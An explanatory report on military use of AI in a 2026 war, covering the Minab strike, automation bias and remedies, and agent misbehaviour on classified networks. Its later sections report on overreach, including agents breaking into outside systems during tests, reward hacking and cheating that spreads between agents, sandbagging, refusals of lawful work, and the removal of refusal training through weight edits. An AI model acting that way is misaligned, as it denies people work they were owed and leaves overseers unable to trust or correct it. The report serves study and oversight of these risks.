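The press accounts mostly agree about this outdated entry but disagree about AI's role. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the analysts who had built the target list over many years. They said that reviewers would normally look at such a target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but that the reviewers had little reason to doubt it without comparing new and old photographs.

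Later reports describe missed warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* reports that three sources told CNN that staff, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence. The alerts appeared in the Pentagon's target-development software. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school. O'Connor writes that other reports cited officials who blamed over-reliance on AI.

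Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The known facts are consistent with this, since software can display an alert that people ignore. But someone decided to let staff proceed without answering the alert, and a safer design would have made them answer it first.

Defense One concludes that Maven let staff choose targets faster than they could check them. This is plausible, but the school was on a list prepared before the war, so the military had years to correct the entry. Maven's speed may have made the mistake harder to catch at the end, even if it didn't cause it.

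No public evidence shows whether a language model handled the Minab file. Claude might have summarised it and left out the note about a school, summarised it correctly for someone who didn't read the summary, or never received it. Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. Anthropic cannot see the prompts. Investigators could find out only if the military kept full records.

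The Pentagon had not published its findings as of November 26. It gave the inquiry to a general from outside CENTCOM, and lawmakers say the general submitted an initial report in April that CENTCOM has held since, according to Egypt Independent. An official told CNN that the findings were delayed because investigators needed to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. By July the administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, a US official told the Associated Press (2026).

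### A ship with no nuclear parts

AI's part is clearer in another incident from the same war, one that ended without an attack. In spring 2026 an intelligence report circulated across the American military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reports that the military began planning a response. The intelligence report was false, and its writers had used AI to produce it, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). American forces nearly intercepted and boarded the ship.

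Mehta reports in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* that officials found the error shortly before the planned operation. Human review therefore worked, but only after the claim had spread widely and others had based plans on it. Each new reader probably assumed that somebody earlier had checked it. The incident also shows that a model that only helps write reports can bring two nuclear powers close to a confrontation.

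### The case for using these systems

The practical benefits are large. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, could match the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A commander with spare staff can compare more options, including ones that avoid a crowded street. A model could also read every note in 1,000 target files, which a tired officer won't do.

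People also kill civilians by mistake without AI. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported it was descending towards them. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul after the strike team convinced itself that an aid worker was moving explosives. The Air Force's inquiry blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

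Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake at Minab, because the school appeared in public sources, including Iranian business listings, and satellite photographs showed its new walls and separate entrance. A model that searched those sources might well have caught the mistake, but on an isolated network staff would have to supply the maps and listings and keep them up to date. Otherwise, the model would repeat the DIA's mistake in more confident terms.

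He also compares military AI to self-driving cars, which can cause terrible accidents and still be safer than human drivers. Car companies can measure safety by counting crashes per million miles. The military equivalent would be wrong strikes per thousand with and without Maven, which nobody outside the military can calculate because armed forces do not publish the data.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. In one of its cases, the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men, and a third man lost an arm. The survivor told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim.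 If he was telling the truth, people misidentified the men in a vehicle that Maven had correctly detected.

### Speed, skill and responsibility

The critics worry mainly about speed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence and confirm that a target is legitimate. He also thinks leaders have confused the number of strikes with progress in the war. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November.

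*AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), by Probasco and colleagues at CSET, argues that AI systems can help commanders understand a situation and act faster, but that armed forces should define what each system is for and train the people who use it. A system may fail if the battlefield differs from its training data or if an officer uses it for a task it wasn't tested for. For example, a commander who has relied on a model for months to summarise reports might start asking it what the enemy will do next.

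The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, accepts that AI could help protect civilians by gathering more information faster. Its *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019) also warns that over-reliance on AI could lead to worse decisions and violations of the law. It mainly argues that legal duties apply to people, so a machine's output must support their judgment, not replace it. These duties include doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence at Minab as a failure to take all feasible precautions, whatever software was involved.

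Officers may also lose skills that they no longer practise. The best evidence again comes from doctors. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in a Lancet journal found that specialists at four Polish clinics detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop. A military staff of 20 that has replaced 2,000 people could have the same problem if a cyberattack forced it to work by hand.

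Responsibility is also hard to assign when many people contribute to a mistake. At Minab, some analysts missed a fence, others may have ignored an alert, lawyers relied on the file, and a commander approved the plan. A language model adds a contributor that nobody can punish. The law still holds the commander responsible, but blaming only the commander is hard to justify if they had no realistic chance of finding the error.

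### Which remedies work

Training is the most popular remedy, but its effect depends on its content. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice but no better at noticing what the machine had missed. Practice with real failures seems more useful. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that trainees who had experienced a diagnostic aid's mistakes checked its later advice more thoroughly, although some still accepted a wrong diagnosis. Officers should therefore practise on target files in which the model has left out something important.

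A forced delay gives people time to think but doesn't ensure that they do. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people tried to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to wait for the advice, some had to request it, and others had to give their own answer before seeing it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations to the advice did. Participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so officers under pressure would probably ask to turn such features off.

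More direct evidence supports having people record their own judgment first. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) had participants judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice harmed participants' judgments more when they saw it before judging for themselves than when they saw it afterwards. An officer could write "barracks, last photographed in May, no sign of civilians" before opening the model's assessment. This takes a minute or two per target, which is practical for planned targets but too slow for an incoming missile.

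Skitka and colleagues also found that two-person crews missed as many problems, and followed as much wrong advice, as people working alone. A second source of information can help more if it is independent. In the invented example, careful reviewers leave 20 wrong targets out of 1,000. A check against recent photographs and public maps that caught half of those would leave 10, while a second reviewer using the same database as the first might catch none.

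The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want such cross-checks to run automatically and send anomalies to a person. To prevent another Minab, the software should also block approval of any target whose evidence is too old until someone rechecks it. If 300 of the 1,000 targets each need an hour of rechecking, 25 people can finish in one 12-hour shift. When planners have kept a target list for years, most of this work can happen before a war starts.

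Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was failing to check the results. Without such checks, no one can tell whether a tool makes strikes better or worse. He added that militaries rarely get features that prevent harm to civilians because they rarely ask for them.

A military can also test how well its reviewers catch errors before anyone is hurt. Airport security systems insert fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners examine, and a targeting staff could do the same with 50 proposals it knows to be wrong. Software would have to remove the planted proposals before any order went out. If reviewers catch 30 of the 50, their commander has some grounds to trust their approvals, but if they catch only ten, the commander should cut the number of targets or add reviewers.

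## Can the model itself misbehave inside a classified network?

A model can break its instructions even when no enemy has tampered with it and its user has done nothing wrong. Suppose an analyst tracking a foreign navy asks a model to resolve every contradiction in sixty overnight reports, and software counts how many remain. The model could bring the count to zero by deleting the reports that disagree, or it could open a closed compartment with a password it found in a file. Such misbehavior is different from an error, such as confusing two submarines with similar names, and from an attack, in which the model follows a sentence that the foreign navy planted in a message.

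Deleting the reports would be reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Models can learn this in training, because developers often reward a model when its work passes an automatic check, and a model may be able to pass without doing the work. Using the password would be overreach. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, rates overreach by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended. It is hard to establish whether an agent acted knowingly, since a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its behaviour. Researchers call a model misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

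### Why agents raise the stakes

A chatbot's answer has no effect until a person acts on it. An agent writes files, runs code and sends messages, often through hundreds of steps that nobody reads at the time. If an agent oversteps its instructions in one action out of 10,000 and a typical job takes 200 actions, about 2% of jobs will include at least one such action. An agency that runs 500 jobs a day can then expect about ten jobs in which an agent oversteps. The effects can also last, because other agents and analysts may rely on a file that the agent changed.

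Claude worked more like a chatbot than an agent in the Pentagon's Maven system, according to Lauren Kahn, but the armed forces are moving towards agents. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of such software.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

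Other companies had similar problems on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta then became the third major AI company to disclose such a break-in, which also followed a misconfiguration.

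In another case, the internet connection was deliberate. The UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had asked for hacking and switched off the safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models, so this rate of about one in five is a poor guide to how often a model would overstep while summarising radio traffic.

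Models also misbehave in tests that involve no real victims. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents overreached, deceived their operators or both. On the hardest test tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating.

### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) raised the company's risk rating for misalignment of its models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), thought "low" was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods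 would have detected a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

The "low" rating should give an agency little comfort, because it concerns only catastrophic harm. A model that will almost certainly not cause a catastrophe may still delete inconvenient reports. If safety depends on the model's limited abilities, it also weakens with each new version the agency installs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals largely with the company's internal use of its models. Anthropic monitors that use, but it cannot monitor anything on a classified network. For use outside the company, the report claims that catastrophic harm is less likely, but that an attempt by a model would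 be only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agency that has tested one agent still knows little about how a group will behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their code was faulty, so correct code failed it. Agents could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break their instructions and cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test.

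Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, the agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier work, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not reliably stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one cheat out of 172, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected. They had seen a method that worked on the test, even if the reviewer disapproved of it.

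In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated even though the record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions that told agents code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who worked without it. An agency could easily make the same mistake by telling its AI agents that the system accepts any summary with 25 working citations.

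Early warnings greatly reduced cheating. A single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 did after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 after two warnings. Once the cheat had been accepted in the record, however, 82% still cheated after a warning. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had been empty.

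These experiments planted the first cheat in most cases and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates may not carry over to intelligence work. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

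### Checks that no agent makes

A team of AI agents can also cause harm while every agent follows its instructions. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between saving patients' lives and meeting the budget.

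The test compared a single agent doing this job alone with a team in which a manager agent divided it among eight others. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which means it missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only one for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models, so a small gap on one task doesn't mean a model will have a small gap on another.

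Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system for dangerous failures. When they found one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's job. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write a safety specification for the whole system and make one agent responsible for enforcing it.

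This remedy is awkward on a classified network because the safety lead in the study could change any file, while an agency wants each agent to have as little access as possible. If a team's work spans several compartments, a lead that reads all of it needs access to every compartment, and so does anybody who reads its report. The agency could appoint a lead within each compartment and have a suitably cleared person check the combined result. It could also let the lead read files and stop the work but not change anything. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test these variations.

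### Does isolation make misbehaviour less dangerous?

An agent behind a working air gap cannot break into an outside company, which is a substantial benefit after the incidents during tests in 2026. The gap is also harder to remove by accident than the barriers in those tests. A wrong setting can connect a test environment to the internet, but connecting a properly isolated system would require somebody to join two physically separate networks.

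Inside the network, though, the barriers between compartments are mostly software settings, which can fail just as the test environments did, and the data behind them is far more sensitive. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot programme that uses AI to help manage classification, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If an agent in such a programme could change labels and had a target for clearing a backlog, it might meet the target by lowering the classification of thousands of documents. The agency's search filter would then show secrets to people not authorised to see them.

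Isolation also makes misbehaviour harder to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work for break-ins, but missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed 9.2 million of these that an initial scan had flagged. Anthropic could run these searches because it held the records. On a classified network, the agency has to keep and search the records itself, with fewer specialists and perhaps a weaker model.

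Outside researchers have even less access. The team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI's offices. To investigate a similar incident on a classified network, the team would need clearances and access to each compartment involved, which can take months to arrange.

Repairs may also be slow. If a model tends to delete files, the lasting fix may be a new version, which the agency must bring in and test. Until then, the agency can remove the model's permission to delete. One advantage of a static model is that an agency can study the same version for a long time. But the agents in Vaid's experiments also had fixed weights, and a change in what they read was enough to make cheating go from rare to nearly universal. Testers therefore need to give a model the shared files and other agents' work that it will see in use.

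It is unclear how much of this testing the US government does. In May 2026, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the administration might require the Pentagon to safety-test models used by federal, state and local governments. The White House has since discussed a framework for evaluating advanced models with OpenAI and Anthropic, but Semafor reports that the framework covers cybersecurity risks and that officials do not plan to publish the details.

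### Refusing lawful work

Suppliers train models to refuse harmful requests, partly to prevent misuse, but refusals can also block legitimate military work. For example, a medic may need to know what injuries a certain mine causes, and an analyst may need to understand how a terrorist group makes its bombs.

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, put 221 such questions to 31 public models. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions without help from AI. The results varied widely:

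| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0% |

These figures greatly overstate how often a model would refuse ordinary staff work, because the veterans chose questions they expected models to refuse. GPT-5.2 also answered thousands of questions about nuclear crises in the CSIS study. The researchers tested public versions, and suppliers can loosen the rules for government customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Still, even rare refusals may be a problem for an officer who needs an answer quickly.

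FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models, and they argue for "zero refusals". They altered the weights of one of their models to suppress refusals. Its answer rate rose from 3% to 69.5%, and its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. They did not report whether the altered model became more likely to cheat or exceed its permissions as an agent. An agency would need to know this before using such a model.

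The result also weakens the idea that trained refusals can protect the public from an agency. A government with a model's weights and some skilled engineers might be able to remove much of that training, at least from a small model like EdgeRunner's.

### Obeying any order

The case for an obedient model is that lawful military work often involves violence and that officers, not software, are responsible for the orders they give. A model also often has too little information to determine whether a request is legal.

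Soldiers, however, have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and large abuses have usually needed many people's cooperation. Suppose an official wants files on everyone who attended a protest. The job might once have taken twenty analysts, any of whom could have refused or gone to the inspector general. A team of AI agents that never refuses could do it for one official overnight. This is a good reason to oppose zero refusals, even though a model will sometimes refuse requests it should accept.

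A model that won't do a task should at least refuse openly. If it pretends to comply but does the work badly, a commander may rely on a plan without knowing that the model weakened it. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and Anthropic lists it as a threat in its risk report.

For most borderline requests, the model could state its objection and pass the request to a person who can approve it. The log would then record who overrode the objection and why. An agency could reserve absolute refusals for a few acts that no lawful task requires, such as altering the log or preventing a shutdown.

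### Limits on what an agent can do

Agencies cannot yet show that a model will never misbehave, so they need to limit the damage when it does. The clearest public example comes from US Army Cyber Command, which defends and attacks computer networks. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the command's AI agents first work in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Human operators check and retrain the agents before letting them into the Army's part of the Defense Department's network, then loosen the restrictions in steps. The article does not say whether that part includes classified systems.

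The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". This is encouraging, but he did not say how many tasks the agents had completed or how closely anybody had searched for violations. A search can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search did with one of its four.

The principle of least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its current task requires. The agent that sorts the navy analyst's sixty reports, for example, could be allowed to read those reports and write one new file, with no access to passwords or other folders. Eubank described something similar when he said that the agents are "only allowed to do so much". By contrast, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR found that agents at AI companies often have permissions comparable to employees', and it knew of no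 company with strict requirements for human oversight of what the agents do.

Agents should also work in ways that people can undo. For example, an agent can edit a copy of a database, leaving the original unchanged until someone approves the edits, and deleted files can stay recoverable for 30 days. But people can't undo a message that a commander has acted on or a secret that someone has read. Agents therefore need human approval before they send such messages or disclose secrets, and before they change labels, permissions or logs. The list of actions that need approval has to be short, so that people still read each request.

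Someone must also be able to stop the agents. Congressman Ted Lieu's office called for a kill switch in August in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). The supplier can't operate one on an air-gapped network, so the agency's own staff must have it and practise using it. If 200 agents each take 20 actions a minute, a five-minute delay in stopping them allows 20,000 more actions. A drill should check that the command reaches agents started by other agents, and that staff can repair work left half finished. President Trump's June memorandum requires AI systems that staff can monitor and correct, but agencies have not published results of shutdown drills on classified networks.

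### Telling the developer what went wrong

A developer needs to know about a fault to correct it, but an agency cannot simply send it a secret transcript. Agency staff could instead recreate the incident with invented material. For example, if an agent deleted contradictory submarine reports, they could give the same model made-up parcel delivery records with the same number of contradictions and the same instructions. If the model deletes those records too, the agency can send the developer the whole test, with the model's version and settings. If it doesn't, developer staff with security clearances may have to examine the original incident inside the network.

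Even if the tests are invented, a series of reports about agents that mishandle ships' positions would suggest what the agency is working on, so a classification officer should review each report and vary the subject matter. The agency can also delay non-urgent reports and send them in batches.

The Defense Department already gives Anthropic feedback on its models, according to the District Court, but it is not publicly known whether this includes misbehaviour by agents. Disclosure standards are unsettled outside classified networks too. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), lists them among the open questions after this summer's incidents. Experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no US government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They proposed a federal body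 that could demand documents and testimony and examine the systems involved. To investigate incidents on a classified network, the body would also need a legal right to enter the relevant compartments.
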